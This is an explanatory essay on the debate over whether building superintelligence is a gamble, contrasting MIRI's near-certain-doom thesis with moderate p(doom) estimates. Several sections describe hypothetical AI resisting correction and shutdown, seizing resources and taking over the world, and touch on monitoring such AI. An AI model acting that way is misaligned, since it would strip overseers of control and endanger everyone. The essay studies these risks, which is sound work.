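# Is building superintelligence a gamble? The objection that failure is nearly certain

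## Who calls superintelligence a gamble, and who objects?

Many people who warn about superintelligent AI describe building it as a gamble with humanity's survival. A smaller group, led by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that calling it a gamble implies a fair chance of winning, when they believe success with present methods is close to impossible.

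Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet, though the leading AI companies are working towards one. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses a narrower and more practical definition, AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically important activity, such as economics, science and war. Nobody in this dispute is worried about AI that surpasses people only at poetry or chess.

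Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard because developers shape a modern AI's aims only indirectly. They train a very large network on data, reward the behaviour they like, and test the result. An AI that ends up with other aims is misaligned. A misaligned chatbot may be only a nuisance, but a misaligned superintelligence could take control of the world away from people, which is what most participants mean by catastrophe.

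P(doom) is researchers' half-joking shorthand for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. It expresses a degree of belief, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that definitions differ and that people often leave out the period they mean. Some would count an engineered disease that kills a large part of the population, or a social collapse after a cyberattack, while others count only extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the term can also include humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

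The word "gamble" conveys more than a percentage. It implies that the people building superintelligence know what they could win or lose, have a real chance of winning, and could choose not to play. The winnings would be things like cures for most diseases and enormous wealth, and the stake is the life of everyone on Earth. Most people who use the word mean it as an accusation that a few companies are betting with everyone's lives. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the accusation but dispute that there is a real chance of winning.

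### Russian roulette and ten per cent

A person can call superintelligence a gamble and still think the odds are poor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the author of a standard textbook on AI, is an example. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One pull of the trigger on a six-chamber revolver with one bullet kills one time in six, or about 17%. Russell did not offer that as an estimate, but it falls within the range he attributes to the industry. In November 2026 he said that the heads of the main AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20, 30, even 50% if they succeed in building superintelligence, according to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. He was more pessimistic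 in that interview than the metaphor suggests. He asked how anyone keeps power forever over entities more powerful than people, and said that a positive answer seems extraordinarily hard to find.

The language of gambling reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The controversy grew when a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that people there really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried his full reply, in which he also admitted that the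 company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added that more senior employees are more concerned, though Fortune (2026) noted that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

Hubinger's estimate is one of the more precise ones because it is specifically about the death of all humans and has a time limit. However, it isn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it also covers futures in which nobody manages to build it by 2036 or governments stop the attempt. His probability of extinction if somebody does build it could be much higher than 10%, but it can't be worked out from this figure alone.

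Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind present AI, has given several estimates of the risk, which can support either a moderate or a gloomier view. One was a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, which he called a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem* (2024) cites both statements. People usually credit him with a 10 to 20% estimate for extinction caused by AI, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

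In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), which is vaguer than extinction and presumably includes more. He gave the other 75% to things going really, really well, which leaves no room for a middling future. This split reads more like a way to convey seriousness than the result of a calculation.

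A year later, Amodei no longer liked such numbers. After Coxon's resignation, CNN asked him what chance he gave to AI killing all humans (the exchange is in the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*). He replied that a bare 10% sounds like "a roll of the dice", and that it is more illuminating to split the future into paths, with very low risk on the right ones and possibly more than 10% on the wrong ones. This is also an objection to the gamble framing, but from the opposite direction to MIRI's. Amodei thinks that the industry and governments can still steer the outcome, which a gambler cannot do once the dice are thrown. He rejects the objection that failure is nearly certain, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) he describes the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling.

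Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is higher in the moderate range. In October 2026 he wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he sees about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026). His estimate has no time limit, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's, which covers a decade. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has given estimates as high as 20%.

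Some well-informed people think all of this is overblown. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks alongside Hinton, thinks any figure for the probability of doom is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI may well surpass human intelligence and that training cannot reliably give it human values, but doubts that intelligence alone would let it overpower everybody. These sceptics would also object to the word "gamble", because it makes losing sound too likely.

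The meaning of a percentage also changes with the audience. Axios observed during the uproar over Coxon's post that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can stand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would board, and most listeners would hardly consider whether the true figure is 10% or 90%, but that difference is MIRI's whole point.

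### Loaded dice

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. According to MIRI's own history, by 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that their work or anyone else's would succeed in time. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into telling the public and politicians so. It now calls for a stop to AI development until somebody has solved alignment.

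Yudkowsky has more influence than the institute's size would suggest. He started LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He also helped several of the leading AI companies get started, though he objects to building superintelligence. Soares, MIRI's president, worked at Microsoft and Google before spending more than a decade on alignment.

Their objection to moderate-sounding odds reached a general readership in March 2023, just after an open letter asked AI labs to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little. In his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly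 smart AI under anything like current circumstances is that literally everyone on Earth dies. He specified that he meant this was the obvious thing that would happen, not "some remote chance".

The TIME essay put no percentage on that, but *The Problem* gives one. MIRI states there that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It also calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene, and reports that its research leadership would put the likelihood "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response.

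That condition is about policy, which makes the claim stronger than it may look. The futures without an aggressive policy response include some in which companies fail to build superintelligence. If the probability of extinction is above 90% across all of these futures, it must be at least as high in those where somebody does build superintelligence, provided that the extinction MIRI has in mind comes from superintelligence. But the figure doesn't account for how likely an aggressive policy response is, so it isn't a forecast that humanity will probably die.

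Soares says the same in conversation. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that building superhuman AI soon, with anything remotely like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". Greenberg restated the argument as saying that powerful minds without good intentions might do things that greatly harm us. Soares accepted the gist but objected to the word "might". He answered in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that if such AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

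The month before, Yudkowsky and Soares had published the book that gave the view its slogan, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people argue that humanity must take the gamble now, because superintelligence could cure ageing and more people die with every year of delay. Yudkowsky replies to this argument on the book's companion website, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* He agrees that the benefits would be great, and says that he and Soares would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But they write that the dice for superhuman AI are "dramatically loaded against us", and that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill the patients it was supposed to save. They argue that ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools for medicine and the preservation of brains after death would all give the sick better odds.

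Yudkowsky and Soares talk about dice and gambling as readily as Russell does, and in the same answer they call their preferred medical options a roll of the dice too. Like him, they object that nobody has asked the sick, or their families and countrymen, whether they want to play. The loaded-dice metaphor still implies that some throw might win. But Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the throw is fair, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since humanity could take the time to do the job properly.

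They have not softened their position since the book came out. The statement about 90% was still on MIRI's website in July 2026. In October of that year, Soares put the odds that humanity does not have ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (a 401(k) is an American retirement account). This is consistent with "upward of 90%", because that figure assumes superintelligence is built, while the ten-year odds also depend on whether it arrives in that time. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does, would put the chance of death by superintelligence within the decade at 54%. That person could honestly state either the 90% or the 54%, but a newspaper reader who saw only the 54% would group them with Irving.

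A few people outside MIRI give estimates as high or higher. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that humans cannot control a superintelligence at all, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. His position is more hopeless than MIRI's, since MIRI expects that safe ways of building such an AI exist in principle. PauseAI's list of estimates, which appears to run from highest to lowest, has Yampolskiy first and Yudkowsky second. The list also includes Russian roulette for scale. Yudkowsky comes just above ten pulls of the trigger, which, with a fresh spin each time, kill with a probability of 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Amodei comes just above a single pull. PauseAI compares both estimates to the same game, and it asks its readers to stop the companies from gambling "however high your p(doom) is".

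The two camps are less clearly separated than such a ranking implies. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. His prediction about losing control is close to what MIRI has argued for years, but he says only that most people "could" die, while Soares drops the "could".

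## What exactly is said to be nearly certain?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out most of the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares attach to the claim. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who work on governance at MIRI, quote a longer version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In that version, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that developing superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything remotely like "the present understanding of AI", would lead to human extinction.

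"It" means superintelligence, not today's chatbots or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scher and colleagues define as a system that performs at human level in all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come before superintelligence and think it is also dangerous, partly because it could automate AI research and so speed up the development of superintelligence. But if a company built AGI tomorrow and everyone were still alive a year later, that would not refute the thesis.

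"Anyone" includes even the most careful and well-intentioned builders. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that every group is far from making an AI that still follows its operators' intent once it has become a superintelligence. On this view, an American company and a hostile dictatorship would lose control in much the same way, because neither knows how to keep it, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race. Amodei, by contrast, assumes that a lot depends on who builds superintelligence and how when he talks of right and wrong paths.

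"Everyone dies" describes an outcome but not how it would happen. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the thesis could be true even if people simply used a superintelligence to make a biological weapon. MIRI's arguments are mostly about misalignment, though. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in it: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. Many people who think the odds are moderate accept the first premise but reject "almost surely" in the second or "clearly doomed" in the third.

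The thesis also begins with "if", so it doesn't predict that anyone will build superintelligence. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. They explain that they don't mean complete certainty, since a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. The warning is also conditional, because the person shouting hopes the friend will put the vial down. However, the comparison gets some of its force from the fact that poison has killed people before, and superintelligence has no such record.

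The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI at 2.6%, summarised the position in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* as "ban or bust", meaning that either the world gets a global ban or everyone dies, probably soon. Harms thought this conflated separate claims. According to Harms, the book argues that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, that humanity may plausibly build it with something like those methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop building it until they have better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares describe only the first claim as an easy call, and agree that it is hard to predict how soon anyone will build superintelligence. For this reason, Harms dislikes the label "doomer" and describes MIRI's message as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

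The hope rests on the belief that alignment is possible. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier and gloomier list of reasons to expect failure, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not claiming anything was impossible in principle. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thought that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. MIRI likewise hopes for safe AI in the long term but considers it unrealistic for near-term systems. Yudkowsky and his colleagues regard aligning a superintelligence soon, without such a textbook, as nearly hopeless.

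### How 95% and 52% can be the same opinion

Suppose that somebody thinks extinction is 95% likely if a company builds superintelligence soon with present methods, and 10% likely otherwise. "Otherwise" takes in every other future, including a halt, a long delay in which alignment research catches up, and a technology that never gets that far. Suppose also that this person gives the first case a 50% chance. To get the overall probability, multiply the risk in each case by the chance of that case and add the results:

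0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525

So this person's overall probability of extinction is 52.5%. They would give that number if asked whether AI is going to kill everyone, but they would say 95% if asked about the risk of extinction from building superintelligence with today's methods. Two people with exactly these beliefs could end up arguing because each had quoted a different number.

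The overall probability also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If the same person read that the great powers were close to agreeing a halt, and lowered the chance of the dangerous case to 20%, the overall probability would fall to 27%. If the talks collapsed and the person raised that chance to 80%, the overall probability would be 78%. In both cases the person would still think that superintelligence built with present methods is 95% likely to kill everyone.

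It is just as easy to mistake matching overall estimates for agreement. Someone who puts the risk at 60% with present methods and 45% otherwise, and thinks both cases equally likely, also arrives at 52.5%. But this person believes a halt or better methods would make little difference, while the person in the original example thinks they would remove most of the danger.

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI don't always use the same condition. The book's thesis depends on the techniques and understanding used to build superintelligence, MIRI's figure of more than 90% assumes there is no aggressive policy response, and the passage about the poison depends on whether "the international community" steps in. These conditions overlap a good deal, since MIRI hopes a strong policy response will keep anyone from using present methods. But they aren't identical, so a percentage given for one doesn't necessarily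 apply to another.

### Will anyone build it with present techniques?

A conditional probability is of little use if its condition will never hold, and critics of the thesis say this one won't. In a LessWrong discussion about what might replace p(doom), one critic objected to the suggestion that people give their probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. The critic argued that nobody will do that, because the techniques will have changed by the time anyone can build it, and much of the question is whether those later techniques will be good enough. The conditional number could therefore drastically overestimate the risk. The critic also predicted that people would repeatedly mistake answers to this conditional question for forecasts of what will happen on the present course.

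The field changes quickly. Scher and colleagues note that within five years it went from systems that couldn't hold a conversation to ones that solve hard exam questions. Harms agrees that several paradigm shifts could come before superintelligence. He doubts that developers will make meaningful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. He thinks it may come to look as obsolete as writing an AI's goals by hand. So MIRI's side can't be assuming that current methods will stay the same.

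The reply depends on the words "anything remotely like". Yudkowsky and Soares worry about current techniques because developers grow an AI instead of crafting it, so nobody can tell by inspecting it what it is aiming at. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they call it a pipe dream to give such an AI a deep and lasting motivation to do what people mean, especially with rival developers racing ahead. A better training algorithm that still grows an unreadable network would therefore count as "remotely like" current techniques. The thesis also has a separate clause about understanding, and a new technique does not by itself improve understanding. It may even reduce it, because researchers will have had less time to study the new kind of system.

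Later techniques could also be more dangerous than present ones. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence will come from a very different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, and he expects it to be more dangerous than today's large language models. If he is right, the critics are correct that present techniques won't produce superintelligence, and the number based on them is too low.

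There may not be much time for methods to improve either. In its introductory essay, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Scher and colleagues describe how AI systems that do AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. In that time, the techniques could change several times while human understanding of them hardly improved. Their proposed treaty accounts for a possible change of paradigm by restricting some research into algorithms as well as the size of training runs, and by letting the restrictions widen if another approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

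But the broader this condition is, the harder the thesis is to defend. If "anything remotely like current techniques" means only today's methods, the thesis is easier to defend but may never apply. If it means every method that grows a network, the thesis will very likely apply, but Yudkowsky and Soares then have to show that none of these methods would work, including those nobody has invented yet. They would also have to settle the meaning in advance. Otherwise, if a company did build a safe superintelligence, they could say that its techniques were not remotely like current ones.

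The critics have shown that 95% is not a forecast, but not that it overstates the danger of the present course. For that, they need a reason to expect later techniques to be safer, not just different. The dispute over the condition doesn't explain all of the disagreement either. A commenter on Harms's essay quoted Bentham's Bulldog's definition of misalignment by default, which also assumes that people build superintelligence with "roughly the methods we're currently using". Bentham's Bulldog accepts almost the same condition as MIRI and still thinks that things would probably turn out well.

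### Would it really be everyone?

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world and would be inclined to. Whether this would lead to human extinction is more controversial. A person can accept nearly all of MIRI's case about losing control and still reject the claim that everyone would die.

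Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the point before the book came out, in an online discussion of MIRI's communications. He did not object to saying that misaligned AI "will kill literally everyone" if the speaker thinks this more than 75% likely, but he suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares did not think it that likely. He quoted Soares as saying that he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", or in an alien zoo. Soares added that he hadn't thought much about which of these fates was likely, because it doesn't much matter compared with securing "the cosmic endowment", meaning the galaxies that a flourishing civilisation could reach.

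Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that he would not feel comfortable saying AI is going to kill everyone on the default trajectory if he gave even a 10% chance to a small future of that kind. He thought it far less likely, and would be surprised if Soares put it at 10% or more. He agreed that the loss of the long-term future matters more morally than the deaths, at least when he is thinking as a philosopher. But he saw nothing deceptive in stressing the deaths, since he believed the prediction and was horrified by the idea of his family and friends all dying. If MIRI came to expect that some people would survive, he would want it to change its message, even if the new message had less force.

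Greenblatt then asked why Bensinger thought survival so unlikely. He argued that once a misaligned AI controlled everything, keeping a reasonable fraction of humans alive and happy would probably take less than a millionth of its resources, so even a very weak motive might be enough. The AI might care about humans a tiny bit, perhaps because training had left it with some respect for existing creatures. Or it might expect a reward from somebody else who cares about humans, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt also included acausal trade as a possible motive. This is a speculative kind of bargain in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other reasons.

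Paul Christiano had made a similar objection to one of Soares's posts. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%. Soares replied that he had only meant to establish that an AI utterly indifferent to people would kill them, since many readers were stuck on this more basic point. Greenblatt and Christiano both accept that point, but question whether an AI would be utterly indifferent.

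Around the time the book appeared, Greenblatt gave a longer version of his argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks who dies. The largest danger is industrial expansion, in which the AIs build so fast that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. He estimates that sparing people would probably delay this by less than a month and require well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail anyway, for instance because the AIs are impatient or competing with one another. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

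After some adjustments, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. A weak motive would help little against the other dangers. The AIs might kill people to make the takeover safer, which he thinks adds about 5%, or might actively want people dead, which adds about 4%. The total is about a 25% chance of literal extinction given a takeover. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so on average around half of humanity dies. According to the subtitle of the notes, which Redwood Research published, large fractions of people will die but literal extinction "seems unlikely".

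These figures are guesses multiplied together, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, but they show how much the word "everyone" matters. Someone might think a misaligned takeover is 95% likely if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If they share Greenblatt's view of what follows, they should put extinction by that route at 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24%, even though they are almost certain that humanity would lose control of its future.

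Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target. They write that an AI with a slight concern for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or might edit people into something it liked better. They doubt that a small preference would survive intact among the AI's other preferences, and compare this to how conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. They also say that a few happy humans in a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could have filled the stars. That is a reason to regret such an outcome, but it doesn't affect whether everyone dies.

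A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a related objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly values humans may devote no resources to them if it always has a better use for the matter. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, a willingness to make small sacrifices for creatures that already exist. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter saw no reason to expect this human trait in an AI produced by reinforcement learning.

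After further discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to about 35%. He thought it only about 35% likely that the AIs would themselves care enough to spend resources on human survival. Most of his remaining optimism depended on trade with outsiders whom nobody has met. He thought this trade about 75% likely to give the AIs an incentive to keep humans alive, if the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for some other outcome. Another respondent expected either few deaths or nearly total ones, reasoning that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would then have to kill them. That respondent put average deaths after a takeover at around 89%, which is much closer to MIRI's view than to Greenblatt's.

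The claim that everyone would die is the least secure part of the thesis. Bensinger's confidence is justified only if the AI's concern for people is almost exactly zero or badly distorted, and nobody else gives it enough reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt's view requires only that one of several weak motives be enough for the AI to spare people, but there is little evidence for any of them. He doesn't think people should act very differently depending on who is right.

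### Asserting it and being 90% sure of it

Many reviewers complained that the book doesn't justify the confidence of its title. Harms thinks they misread its argument. On his account, the book makes the claim about the world that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die. It does not claim that readers, given what they know, should believe this with more than 90% probability.

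A geologist who has studied a volcano for twenty years may write a short pamphlet saying that it will erupt. The pamphlet can be right even if people who have read nothing else on the subject shouldn't be 90% sure of it. Harms accepts that the same is true of the book. He says that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors is probably making a mistake, because no single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident. The authors' own pessimism, he says, comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. If the evidence in the book is inconclusive, that limits how confident its readers should be but doesn't count against the claim itself.

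This answers the complaint that a 250-page popular book can't make a reader 90% certain, but it does less to answer the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares are too sure. They state their confidence on the book's website, where they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and MIRI publishes a percentage. Soares's objection to Spencer Greenberg's "might" was also about confidence, since the events described were the same with or without the word. Someone who asserts something flatly also conveys that they are sure, unless they say otherwise.

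Harms says that inferring the authors are irrational from their confidence is an ad hominem, and that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences that led to that confidence. But if the confidence rests on years of failed attempts that readers can't inspect, readers have to decide how far to trust the authors' reports, so it is fair to ask whether the authors are usually overconfident. Harms's distinction answers a bad objection to the thesis, but the authors' 90% confidence still needs a separate defense.

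Some of their allies choose softer words. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and recommended the book, called his post about it *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. "Probably" fits any figure above 50%, so readers at 55% and 95% could both accept his version. It makes the uncertainty explicit, which the authors do only on their website, but it no longer clearly separates their view from that of Irving, at about 50%. Mowshowitz also quotes Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the book's launch and described it as arguing that current approaches are "liable to kill everyone". Scher and colleagues use even softer words in their treaty paper. They write that AI able to disempower humanity permanently would "plausibly" lead to extinction, and that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed", which Amodei could say as well.

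## Why do they think the dice are loaded?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence will pursue goals, and that developers using present methods have little control over those goals. They think people would survive under very few of the possible goals, that humanity would lose a conflict with such an AI, and that there would be no second try. MIRI makes much the same case in *The Problem*. Someone who accepts weak versions of these five claims has reason to worry about superintelligence, but would have to accept strong versions of all five to conclude that failure is nearly certain.

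### The five claims

When MIRI writes that an AI has a goal, it means that the AI persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The term doesn't imply that the AI has feelings. The chess program Stockfish pursues a goal in this sense on a chessboard. It always plays to win, and it switches plans when an opponent blocks one. According to MIRI, solving a long and difficult problem in the real world takes the same mix of a fixed aim and flexible means. Companies want AIs that can run large projects on their own, and MIRI expects any AI that can do this to pursue goals.

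Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it controls more resources. MIRI infers that an AI with the wrong goal would resist correction and shutdown, even without anything like an instinct for self-preservation. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, applies this reasoning to plans instead of minds. It considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some hugely ambitious feat, such as running a human brain as software. Most of these plans would include gathering resources and eliminating threats, because those steps help with almost anything. Carrying out the chosen plan would therefore very probably kill everyone, no matter who or what had written it.

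This would matter much less if developers could choose the AI's goal. But developers grow an AI instead of designing it, and as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, nobody can look at the billions of numbers that training produces and tell how the model will behave. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be safe if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting any particular goal into the AI. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, and thinks developers are nowhere near the stage at which they would need to choose the goal carefully.

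The main illustration of the inner problem is human evolution. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes but produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste kept people alive when such food was scarce, but it harms them now that they can invent junk food. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, highlights the book's example of ice cream. Someone who knew that humans evolved to need calories might have predicted that they would like fat and sugar, but hardly that they would prefer them frozen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce goals that similarly fit what developers wanted during training but conflict with it once the AI has new options. MIRI doesn't think that rewarding good behaviour solves this, because training a tiger not to eat people teaches it that certain behaviour has certain results but doesn't make it want people to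 live.

On this view, most goals an AI might have would be fatal to humans, even goals that have nothing to do with them. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for something else. It would also have a reason to get rid of people because they could build a rival AI. One objection is that an AI might trade with people instead, since the economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from conquest. When cars replaced horses, for example, people turned the surplus horses into glue.

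To argue that humanity would lose, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and treats this as the least a superintelligence could do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times quicker. But it thinks the scientists would work like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few physical tests. They could also prepare several plans for seizing power in parallel, and only one would have to work.

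Engineers usually learn from their failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could learn to align a superintelligence too if they had enough tries. The difficulty is what they call "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so engineers can experiment on it. After the gap, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. All the testing happens before the gap, but the solution has to work after it on the first try. Adler compares this to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in advance. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed for that reason. The crash cost more than a hundred million dollars, but the lander's builders survived and could try again.

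Anyone who seriously doubts one of these claims also has reason to doubt the conclusion, so being nearly certain of failure requires far more confidence in each claim than worrying about failure does.

| Claim | Enough for serious worry | Needed for near-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence will pursue goals | Some designs would | Practically every design that companies might use would, and persistently |
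| Developers have little control over the goals | Training sometimes instils goals that nobody intended | Training almost never instils goals that stay safe in a far more capable AI |
| Few goals leave people alive and well | Some plausible goals would kill people | Nearly all the goals that training really produces would |
| Humanity would lose | The AI might find a way to win | The AI would beat every defence, including other AIs |
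| Nobody gets a second try | Some failures would be permanent | Earlier, smaller failures would not teach people enough to avoid the fatal one |

Kraus doubts the strong versions of the last two. In the book's story, an AI named Sable takes over the world, and Kraus points out that people could make many of the steps in that takeover harder. A company could react when its AI starts thinking in a language nobody can interpret, guard the file containing the AI's numbers, and use cheap, fast models to read its messages. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AIs, which might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side either. That may be right, but it means their confidence about the conflict depends partly on their confidence about alignment.

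Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to take over. If capability grows gradually, each generation of AI could help to make the next one safe. Adler considers a similar scheme, in which people catch a failed alignment early and switch the AI off, and objects that it too would have to work the first time it mattered. But Adler is torn, and suspects that such measures could add some robustness. Gradual progress can't remove the first dangerous attempt, but it can make the last safe test much more like it. Failure is therefore nearly certain only if the gap between the two is wide, and the argument that there must be a gap doesn't show how wide it is.

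### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when anyone will build superintelligence, whether it will need a new kind of AI, or exactly how it would kill people. Adler explains that their book treats these as hard calls, because small changes in the world could alter the answer. An easy call is a prediction about how something ends up, whatever happens along the way. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even without knowing the path of each molecule. Similarly, a chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without foreseeing any of its moves.

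This answers a common complaint, that people who can't describe the takeover shouldn't predict its result. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes Jack Rabuck, an observer who noticed this misunderstanding in a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer seemed to think extinction required a long chain of events, so that breaking any link would save humanity. Yudkowsky thought survival required a chain of things to go right, and that most other paths led to extinction. On his view, he can expect extinction while knowing very little about the steps that would lead to it.

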